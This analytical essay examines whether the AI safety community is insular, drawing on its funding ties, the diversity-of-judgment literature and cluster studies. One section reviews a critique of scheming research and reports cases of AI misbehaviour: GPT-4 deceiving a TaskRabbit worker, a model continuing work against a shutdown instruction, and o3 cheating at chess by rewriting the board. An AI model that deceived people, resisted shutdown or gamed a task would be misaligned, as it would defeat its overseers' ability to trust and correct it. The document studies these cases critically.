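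Ahmed and colleagues deliberately excluded parallel communities, so their study cannot show that this culture is unusual. They also chose channels that belong to the organised community, so they were likely to find a coherent one. A robustness researcher in Munich who has never read LessWrong would not appear in any of those channels. Only about a sixth of the safety papers at the main conferences in 2026 had a traceable link to that community.

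Ahmed both studies and criticizes the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she worried that philanthropists were placing journalists with safety-influenced views in major newsrooms. She also said that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field. That is more than twice safety's share of papers at the main conferences, though the two shares need not match. A reader defending the field in the comments at Transformer cited a journalism fellowship as evidence of openness. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of their newsroom colleagues would help show whether such funding spreads knowledge or opinion.

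*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) cites the study in an argument about legitimacy, which holds that talk of a risk to all humanity leaves out the question "safety for whom?"

### Funders, evaluators and friends

Transformer traced the community's connections through money, jobs and private life. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI. A small group of like-minded donors also funds much of the training of new researchers, including MATS and a similar programme, ARENA. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed. The outlet therefore had a reason to soften its criticism of these donors, which makes the criticism it published somewhat more credible, but readers can't tell what the article left out.

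The ties matter most for evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests the leading companies' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from those companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, from another funder linked to effective altruism, and from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

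These facts show that people whose job is to judge the companies have personal or professional reasons to think well of them, but not that anyone softened a finding. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the tension in good faith, and the article's firmest claim is that the ties create the appearance of a conflict of interest. If an evaluator without such ties tested the same models and repeatedly reached harsher conclusions, that would be evidence of bias. Such an evaluator may be hard to find, because the companies are where many people learn how the most advanced models work.

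According to the same article, almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some people in effective altruist and rationalist circles there and in London only live with, date and talk online to other members of those circles. The article gives no figures for this, and it acknowledges that academics form couples so often that they have a name for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place.

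Hiring through personal connections mainly saves time on vetting, and it may be less common than it was. One reader called most of the critique "a few years out of date", because programmes recruited among rationalists and effective altruists when few others cared about the subject. The same reader said that BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, now advertises on LinkedIn. Advertising widens the pool of applicants, but it may not much change whom a busy team leader trusts.

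### How closeness could lead to error

The argument that closeness produces mistakes has four steps. A few donors pay for most of the independent work, and researchers who need those donors choose similar topics. Colleagues who share their assumptions then review the results, so mistakes survive longer than they would under hostile scrutiny.

There is good evidence that organisations in the community, at least the non-profits, share funders, partly because few others would pay. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone recruiting for a religion. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. According to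 a reader of the Transformer article, Britain's AI Security Institute has since offered £15 million in grants but could support only half the projects it wanted to.

Common funding can narrow the choice of topics without any instruction from a donor, because applicants learn which proposals succeed. Universities can also discourage some kinds of research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects. Several described university mentors or institutions that discouraged it. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and reach human-level AI, planned to slip in other questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A researcher who left a hub for a university might therefore still face pressure over what to study, from an adviser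 instead of a funder.

As for friendly reviewers, many safety researchers publish first on forums or as preprints. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is itself a sign of insularity. Conference review is not very rigorous either. So many machine learning reviewers now pass their work to ChatGPT that ICML, one of the main conferences, has publicly condemned the practice. The reader who mentioned the British grants also said that most MATS researchers do publish at a main conference.

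Defenders of informal review also point to its speed and to the danger of publishing some findings. For example, researchers who find a method for making a model help with a weapon may want to show it only to people they trust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a four-level scale of disclosure to cover hazardous information and commercial secrets. This would give researchers options between full publication and a message to friends.

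Review inside companies can be biased against alarming results, because a communications department may hold them back. Critics of the safety community usually fear the opposite bias, which may arise when friends who share a fear of AI let such results through too easily. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Moving researchers out of Berkeley would not change what a company allows them to publish.

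The best first-hand evidence that closeness silences criticism comes from *What just happened?*, an essay by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. The researcher says the community failed to call out self-serving arguments because its members feared publicly criticising powerful people and habitually assumed good intentions. The researcher once strongly downvoted a forum post that criticised the community's reluctance to challenge the companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI, and is now horrified by that vote.

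One of the essay's examples is WebGPT, a project that let a language model browse the internet. Its leader presented it partly as safety work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. The essay calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, has argued that this technique mattered little to ChatGPT's effect. The essay's author disagrees, but does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Even if the author is right about all of this, the pressure to stay silent came from wanting to keep influence with a company, so a researcher in another country with the same hopes could have stayed silent too.

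Evidence for the last step, late discovery, is thin. *Epistemic Norms* includes a pilot in which one person coded ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so few papers, the true rate of citing such checks could be as high as 28%. The measure is also flawed because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, when the original paper can no longer cite the replication. A fairer test would follow each paper for two or three years and count attempts to check it, then do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers.

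### Was interpretability over-favoured?

Hendrycks complained that Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers had inflated interest in mechanistic interpretability, a claim about the first two steps of the chain, funding and topics. Other testimony supports parts of it. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, told Transformer that the newcomers ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. If they are right, insularity has led to duplicated work that outside reviewers could have prevented.

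In a reply to the Transformer article, the organiser of a safety training programme recalled a surge of interpretability teams in 2021 and said they had seemed worth supporting. The organiser thinks that interpretability has since explained only small parts of models under artificial conditions, and that the leading researchers at companies are unwilling to establish its limits. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it was pulling back from some of this work.

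It is unclear whether closeness caused the surge. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to fund, which would make any fashionable topic grow. Interpretability also suits academic conferences, and it accounts for more than a quarter of the safety papers in the tracker of machine-learning conferences. If the hubs' funders were responsible, interpretability should make up a larger share of the papers linked to them than of other safety papers. The tracker records each paper's topic and its links to organisations, so its makers could check this.

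The word "over-favoured" is also a difficulty because it implies that the same people and money would have achieved more elsewhere. DeepMind changed course about four years after the surge that the organiser remembered. That may be slow, but there is no comparable figure for how long a more scattered field takes to give up a disappointing method.

### Scheming and the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised the evidence for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. All twelve authors worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest employer in the 2025 headcount of technical safety staff, so the criticism came from inside one of the field's main centres.

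"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was just a repeated demand for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

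Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: too many anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes intentions to models too readily. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. In another study, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers instructed it to, which a model that merely follows instructions would also do.

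They also suggest a way to check whether a model's behaviour is alarming or only the scenario is. Suppose a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. Researchers could give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it were just as inconsistent, its behaviour in the first case would be poor evidence that it was trying to avoid shutdown.

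The dispute is about what a study has to demonstrate. One clear example may be enough to warn that a behaviour is possible, and the researchers who ran a simulated insider-trading experiment offered theirs only as an "existence proof". Claims about how often models scheme in ordinary use need counts, controls and realistic situations. Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the results, and they do not say that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They thought it was fair to say that OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, cheated at chess. Their critique dates from July 2025, so it cannot show how later systems behave.

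Summerfield and colleagues raise the community's closeness once, writing that a small set of overlapping authors from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers, which creates a constant risk of bias and "groupthink". The ape studies do little to support this point. Separate researchers ran separate projects, and by Summerfield and colleagues' own account, affection for the animals, ambition and poor controls misled them. Terrace began as an enthusiast and found the mistake through systematic records. His example is a good argument for better controls, which a close community could adopt without adding members.

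### Disagreement inside the field and views from outside the hubs

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, who differed on many important questions. Many thought that the main danger was a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. This is some evidence against severe groupthink, which one would expect to produce agreement on the main questions. They appear to be the same 17 experts who listed insularity among the community's chief mistakes, which suggests that a field can be insular even when its members disagree.

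aog, in *aog's shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, describes this as a matter of rival scenes. One, around MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, wants to pause or stop the development of advanced AI. Another, around Constellation, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques. aog thinks that close scenes make new ideas more likely, because members can develop a thought that outsiders would find strange. If so, breaking up a scene could cost the field some of its originality, while more contact between scenes might expose errors at a lower price.

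Members may also misjudge one another's views. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that safety work and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but predicted that their community would accept it. People who wrongly think they are in a minority may keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is. Private disagreement therefore only partly answers the charge of groupthink, especially if the fear that *What just happened?* describes is widespread.

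The 2026 survey by Bo and colleagues includes views from universities, and from ethics as well as safety. Technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than those in governance or social research. One governance researcher said of a conference meant to unite the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". A technical researcher saw prejudice on the safety side against work from traditional academia. But respondents rated a lack of collaborators as a smaller obstacle to human-subject research (an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4) than a lack of time (2.6) or funding (2.3).

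Bo and colleagues are based in Toronto and Montreal and recruited mainly through that conference. Over 91% of their respondents lived in North America or Europe, which leaves about eight people from everywhere else, and only one of the 17 interviewees was in Asia. The survey is therefore very little evidence of how researchers in the Global South see the hubs. It also reached only people already working in the field. Interviews with able people who applied and failed, or who never applied because they could not move, would be more useful for the talent argument.

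Ahmed's fieldwork in China suggests how wider contact might inform the hubs' judgment. She told UCLA DataX that when she asks people there whether they feel they are in an AI arms race with the United States, they often say the idea does not shape their discussions. By contrast, *What just happened?* describes its author's understanding that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had scaled up GPT-3 partly to extend the company's lead over China. Ahmed's conversations cannot establish what Chinese laboratories or officials intend, but they give people in Berkeley or San Francisco a reason to check the assumption of a race, which some of them have acted on.

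## Theory: when a more varied group judges better

An outsider who doubts that the United States and China are in an AI race might correct a mistake that people in Berkeley share, or might only add another mistaken opinion. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have tried to work out when a more varied group judges better. Their answers depend on whether the group is averaging separate forecasts, searching for a solution together, or arguing over what an experiment means.

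### Averaging separate estimates

Suppose three experts each guess a number whose true value is 30, and their panel reports the average guess. The squared error of a guess is the square of its distance from the truth, so a guess of 50 has a squared error of 400. For any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = members' average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. With guesses s₁ to sₙ, average c and true value θ, the rule is (c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)². We can prove this by writing each member's error as the guess minus the average, plus the average minus the truth, then squaring and taking the mean over all members. The cross terms vanish because the guesses' differences from their average add up to zero.

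| Guesses (truth is 30) | Average guess | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 50, 52 | 50 | 402.7 | 2.7 | 400 |
| 10, 30, 65 | 35 | 541.7 | 516.7 | 25 |
| 10, 30, 200 | 80 | 9,766.7 | 7,266.7 | 2,500 |

The experts who guessed 48, 50 and 52 all guessed too high, so averaging removed almost none of their error. Those who guessed 10, 30 and 65 were worse on average, but their errors fell on both sides of the truth and largely cancelled. Changing the 65 to 200 makes the group far more varied but its average far less accurate, because it adds 6,750 to the spread and 9,225 to the members' average error.

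Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls this identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem. He illustrates it with seven forecasters who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen new players in 2005. Their squared errors averaged 137.3 and the spread of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of their average prediction was 34.4. Even the best forecaster had a larger squared error, 75.

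Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and the two terms do have equal weight in the equation. But an organiser can rarely change one without changing the other. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more varied of two groups has the more accurate average only if the two groups' members are, on average, equally far from the truth, and that adding variety often moves members further from it.

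The average does not always beat the best member. One of the experts who guessed 10, 30 and 65 was exactly right, and a government that knew which one could have ignored the other two. Averaging is most useful when nobody can tell in advance whom to trust. Even then, a simple average may do badly if the organiser did not pick the members at random, and organisers of expert panels almost never do. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) shows that some set of weights, fixed beforehand, would still make such a crowd wise, though choosing good weights takes some knowledge of the members' errors.

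### The cost of shared errors

An organiser designing a panel needs to know what error to expect, which depends on how correlated the members' errors are. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors rise and fall together.

If n judges are equally accurate, have no general lean towards high or low guesses, and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) judges with unrelated errors. At r = 0.3, a panel of 40 is only as reliable as 40/12.7, or about 3, judges with unrelated errors, and at r = 0.1 it is as reliable as about 8.

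Adding members hardly helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit of 1/r on the number of independent judges a panel is worth, where r is the correlation between its members. At a correlation of 0.3, even a panel of thousands is worth no more than 3.3 independent judges. Halving the panel of 40 makes little difference, since 20 such judges are still worth 3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

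The same arithmetic strongly supports including a few outsiders. If an organiser replaces 5 of the 40 judges with people whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's, the panel becomes equivalent to 4.0 independent judges, up from 3.1. The newcomers' typical error could be almost five times that of the people they replace before the panel's average became less reliable than the original panel's. Complete independence is an optimistic assumption, however, since anyone qualified to sit on an AI panel has probably read much of the same research. If the newcomers' errors correlated at 0.1 with everyone's, including one another's, the panel would be equivalent to 3.7 independent judges.

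These calculations also assume that nobody consistently overestimates or underestimates. Lecture slides by Page give the expected squared error of an average of n estimates as B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n)Cov. B is the bias, or members' average over- or underestimate. Var is the scatter of each member's errors around that bias, and Cov is the part of the scatter that members share. A larger panel reduces only the Var term. If experts like those who guessed 48, 50 and 52 always overestimate by 20, adding a thousand more of them would not reduce that bias. Adding outsiders would reduce it if they erred in the other direction, but increase it if they overestimated by even more.

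Judges' errors can be highly correlated even when the judges have different origins. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%.

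People may share fewer errors than language models trained on similar text, so these numbers do not apply to human panels. The same method can be used for a panel if its experts have answered enough questions with known answers. Without that calculation, it is safer to treat a panel's unanimity as weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

### Searching for a solution together

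Much expert work is a search for a better solution, such as a safer training method, which nobody can find by averaging opinions. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals in such a search.

Their theorem concerns a finite list of possible solutions, one of which is the best. A "problem solver" is a fixed rule that starts at any solution and stops at one at least as good. Members of a team work in relay, each starting where another stopped. Hong and Page assume that:

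- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on;
- a single solver has the highest average performance;
- a solver that has stopped gains nothing by trying again, so copies of it add nothing.

Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are team sizes at which a random team outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals from a bigger random draw. According to Page, this happens because the best solvers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

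His informal version adds two conditions. The pool must be large, because the best ten of only 15 people are almost bound to be varied, and everyone in it must have some skill at the problem. He does not expect anthropologists and economists to produce cold fusion in a physics laboratory, for example. The theorem therefore does not support appointing people with no relevant knowledge to a panel.

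Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value. Each solver searched for high values using an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. The solver 12, 4, 13, for example, checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 13, repeats the cycle, and stops when all three steps fail in a row. There are 6,840 such solvers. A group of ten drawn at random did better than a group of the ten with the highest individual scores.

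In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the team may never reach the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argues that the repaired version is trivial.

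Her illustration uses a pool of six solvers, picked by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always reach the best solution. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 picks are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and together they can do no more than one copy could. The theorem therefore compares the entire pool with one of its members. An employer choosing ten people from a hundred applicants can't choose the same person twice, so the theorem gives no guidance on whom to hire.

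Thompson objects that randomness, not diversity, explains the simulation's result. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. Hong and Page scored two solvers as more diverse when their lists differed in more positions. When Thompson reran the simulation with teams that had the highest possible diversity score, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She adds that one could call the same score "hostility" and conclude that teams should consist of people who dislike one another.

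Defenders of the result reply that random selection works here because it produces variety, which Hong and Page's score measures badly. The solvers 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they take the same three steps. A team could get the highest possible score with only 10 of the 20 step lengths. Thompson's own lists support this reply. Her ten best solvers use only 10 step lengths between them, while her sample random team uses 19. Three of the ten best consist of the same numbers, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders.

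The reply convincingly defends the simulation, but it doesn't show that the theorem is a good guide to choosing people. It also leaves open how often real problems resemble the simulated one, in which solutions are points in a circle with random scores. Expertise counts for little there because a high score at one point doesn't indicate a good solution nearby. When philosophers reran the simulation with neighbouring solutions of similar value, the best performers outperformed varied teams, although varied teams regained the advantage with a larger pool of search rules. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

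### How communication can settle a question too early

In Hong and Page's model, a team's solution never gets worse, because a member moves only to one that is at least as good. Researchers also have to deal with misleading evidence, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing less evidence can sometimes help them.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's models with a group of doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but they don't know that a new one works slightly more often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug looks more promising. After each round, the doctors update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising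 a probability on new evidence. If they all stop prescribing the new drug, they get no more data on it and never correct their mistake.

When the doctors all share their results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can lead everyone to abandon it at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some will miss the bad results and keep prescribing the drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the truth.

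Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of numbers, and the ring's advantage often disappeared. Zollman had given the new drug a success rate of 50.1%. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points at a success rate of 51% and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate, the ring reached the right answer 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

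Less communication therefore helps only when the question is hard, the group is small and each round produces little evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to scarce data by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep testing the unpopular option while everyone sees all the results, or have the field require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

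Some questions in AI safety probably meet these conditions. For instance, few teams study scheming, and each experiment can be interpreted in several ways. And if researchers abandon a method, nobody learns whether it would have worked later, as with the abandoned drug. But moving researchers to other cities would not reduce the flow of information between them if they all read the same forum. The models are a better argument for paying a few groups to continue with unfashionable methods, wherever those groups are.

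Later research broadly supports the point about difficulty. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews experiments in which people in a network searched for good solutions. Limiting what they saw of one another's work sometimes improved the group's result. He also describes two other ways communication can keep a group from using what its members know.

One problem is the information cascade, in which people follow earlier judgments over their own evidence. Suppose people each draw three marbles in private from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first says red. The second has drawn two blue and one red, but infers that the first saw at least two red, so the two draws together either favour red or are evenly split. The second person therefore reasonably says red too, and so may everyone after them, even if most of the marbles drawn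 were blue. The same can happen on a panel whose members speak in turn, but its chair can avoid this by collecting written judgments before anyone speaks.

Unequal influence can also affect a group's judgment. When people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of their contacts, the group's final view leans towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, and two experiments have confirmed this. This helps if those members are also the most reliable. In the network of canonical safety papers, a few people who had moved between institutions connected much of the field, so the field's accuracy may depend a good deal on their judgment.

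### Criticism from different standpoints

People often interpret the same evidence differently, which none of these models allows for. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption may never notice they are making it. One of her examples is the chipped stones found at early human sites. Anthropologists who assumed that men drove human evolution took the stones as evidence that men hunted, while those who assumed that women did took them as evidence that women gathered and prepared plants.

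Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. A careful scientist cannot check an assumption she does not know she holds, but a colleague who does not share it can challenge her to defend it. On this view, a community is objective to the extent that it has public forums for criticism, changes its beliefs in response, holds critics and defenders to shared standards, and does not let rank or social position decide whose arguments count.

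Longino's reason for wanting variety differs from the averaging argument. Opposite errors cancel in an average even if the members never speak, but in Longino's account, criticism helps only if other people answer it. By that standard, a panel gains nothing from appointing a sceptic and then ignoring her comments.

Critics of Longino ask how far equality should extend, since a community could spend all its time answering people who reject well-supported results. Her requirement of shared standards partly answers this, but established members usually have the most influence over those standards. It is also unclear how different a critic must be. The British researchers who compared scheming studies with the ape-language experiments challenged the kind of assumption she has in mind, that a model which disobeys a shutdown order is trying to survive. They worked at one of the field's largest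 centres, so knowledge of another science may have mattered more than distance from the hubs.

Some feminist philosophers make a stronger claim, known as standpoint theory, that people at the bottom of a social order can come to understand parts of it better than those above them. A content moderator in Nairobi may know about ways that filtering training data harms the people who do it, which people in San Francisco have not thought to ask about. That is a good reason to consult her about such work, but not about when human-level AI will arrive.

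### The separate case for legitimacy

The fairness claim in the legitimacy argument rests on the all-affected principle from democratic theory, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Since AI may affect nearly everyone, any panel drawn from a few rich cities seems to violate this principle.

The principle is hard to apply even to ordinary decisions. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends on which options are being considered, so the principle, taken literally, gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything. It also fits factual questions badly. Whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent does not depend on how many people want it to. People the agent might kill have a strong claim to influence what governments do about the model, but this does not make them better judges of the chemistry.

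Expert panels also choose which harms to study and decide how much evidence is enough for a warning. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a serious accident at 5%. Whether to call that "low" depends partly on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed disaster, and people who would be affected differently may reasonably disagree. The all-affected principle is a strong reason to give those people a say. One way to do this is to let a broad group choose the questions and set the threshold for a warning, and to leave the estimates to specialists. Specialists would still make small choices of this kind throughout their work, but affected people would have influence over the choices where their interests matter most.

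A 2003 article by David Cash and colleagues on science for sustainable development distinguished three qualities that make expert advice effective, and these bear on whether people will accept a panel's findings. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. Salience is their relevance to the decision at hand. Legitimacy is the perception that those who produced the advice respected people's differing values and treated opposing interests fairly.

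Cash and colleagues warned that trying to strengthen one of these qualities can weaken another. More countries may regard an AI panel as legitimate if every government nominates one member, but its credibility will suffer if some nominees are diplomats with no technical knowledge. Ten engineers from the leading companies might write a credible and highly relevant report that much of the world dismisses as self-serving. Legitimacy in this sense is a perception, so a panel can have it without deserving it, for example by listing members from 30 countries while three people write the text.

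### Which differences predict different errors

The theories agree that variety makes a group more accurate only if it changes the mistakes people make, the places where they search or the assumptions they question. None of them establishes that differences in nationality, gender, discipline or employer do this. When Hong and Page published their result, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that diversity in the study meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

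Page believes that demographic variety and variety of opinion often go together, because training and life experience shape how people think. That is plausible, but the connection is surely stronger for some questions than for others. Experts' nationality could matter a great deal when they forecast how Chinese laboratories will respond to an American export ban, but hardly at all when they judge whether a method for reading a model's internal states works. Their employer might matter most when a company's income depends on the answer. Zollman calls the relationship between the two kinds of variety complicated and leaves it out of his survey.

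A study of AI judges shows how one could measure the benefit of mixing judges by a label, in this case model family. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check descriptions of goods sold online. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and at 0.34 between families, so family did help predict which judges would make different errors. At those correlations, 21 judges from a single family would be worth 1.8 independent judges. If all 21 came from separate families, they would be worth 2.7, so even the greatest possible mixture would have added less than one independent judge.

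The same test on people would need experts' answers to many questions whose outcomes are now known, along with each expert's nationality, gender, discipline and employer. Researchers could then check whether, among people of similar knowledge, errors correlate less between groups than within them. Studies of teams in other sciences measure results more often than errors, and surveys of AI experts mostly record opinions about events that have not happened. A difference of opinion between two groups is not enough to show that mixing them improves judgement. If experts in one country expect an advance in 2035 and those in another expect it in 2045, a panel drawn equally from both will give an average of 2040. That average will be right if the advance comes in 2040, but 20 years too early if it comes in 2060.

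## Studies of clusters, teams and review panels in other sciences

Researchers have studied clusters and mixed teams in medicine, climate science and industry for decades, with far more data than is available in AI safety. They have mostly measured output and recognition, such as how many patents an inventor files, how often a paper is cited, or which applicant wins a grant. Their results are therefore more useful for judging what a hub adds to its members' work, and whom it discourages, than for judging whether a mixed panel makes smaller errors.

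### Whether clusters make people more productive

Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* argues for spreading AI work across the United States, but it also sets out the case for concentration, which it traces to the economist Alfred Marshall, writing in the 1890s, and to Michael Porter of Harvard. Porter argued that dense clusters get the best performance out of an industry. Marshall thought that neighbours take up one person's new idea and combine it with their own ideas.

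It is hard to test whether working in a cluster improves research, because able people move to successful places. If researchers in Berkeley publish more than those in Lisbon, being in Berkeley may have improved their work, or Berkeley may have attracted people who would have done just as well in Lisbon.

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors in the United States, where the ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of the field's inventors. After allowing for lasting differences between inventors, firms and cities, he found that doubling the number of inventors in the same city and field was associated with about 5% more patents per person. To test whether larger clusters caused the increase, he compared inventors' patenting before and after they moved to another city. He also used changes in the number of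 inventors in other cities as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in cluster size that should not affect local inventors in any other way.

Michael Wiebe (2026), in a comment on the study, found errors in both tests. The test on movers did not use the change in cluster size that moving produces, and Wiebe found no effect when he corrected it. Moretti's code also failed to sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figures from another's when building the instrument. The estimate was no longer statistically significant once Wiebe fixed that error. He adds that wrongly recorded moves might partly explain the null result for movers, so he has removed the evidence for a causal effect but has not shown that there is no effect. The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's article, accepted the comment. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values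 of Top Researchers* (2026) describes this as very rare.

Wiebe also reversed Moretti's finding that patents from larger clusters attract more citations. In his corrected figures, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 4% more patents per inventor but 5% fewer citations per patent. One possible explanation is that big companies file weak patents to use in lawsuits, which safety researchers have no reason to do. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's study because it was the main evidence on clusters behind the funder's housing grants, according to Wiebe's own account, *Moretti replication published in AER*.

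None of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns Moretti's evidence on Kodak. When Kodak declined, the technology cluster in Rochester, New York, shrank, and inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. The drop in productivity looks more like an effect of the shrinking cluster, since Kodak failed because of digital photography, not because nearby inventors were short of ideas. But the evidence comes from one city, and the collapse of its main employer may have hurt other firms in ways unrelated to shared ideas.

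Better evidence of a benefit comes from a preprint, *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026). Top inventors, the most productive 5%, tend to avoid states with high taxes on large incomes, so Murata and Nakajima used tax rates to predict how many would move to each local labour market between 1977 and 2009. They assumed, for example, that taxes in New Jersey affect patenting around San Jose only through the people who move. The arrival of one more top inventor raised local inventors' patenting by 6%. The gain was 4% among local inventors who did not share an employer with the newcomer and had never invented anything with them.

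In Murata and Nakajima's data, the average labour market received fewer than one top inventor every two years, while the area around San Jose received about 22 a year. One more arrival can hardly add 6% there. If the result carries over to AI safety, a senior researcher who settles in Nairobi may help nearby researchers more than one who joins hundreds of others in Berkeley, though Murata and Nakajima did not test this. The 6% also excludes any loss to the newcomer's old city. Most of the study period came before researchers could read one another's work on a forum within hours, so distance may matter less now.

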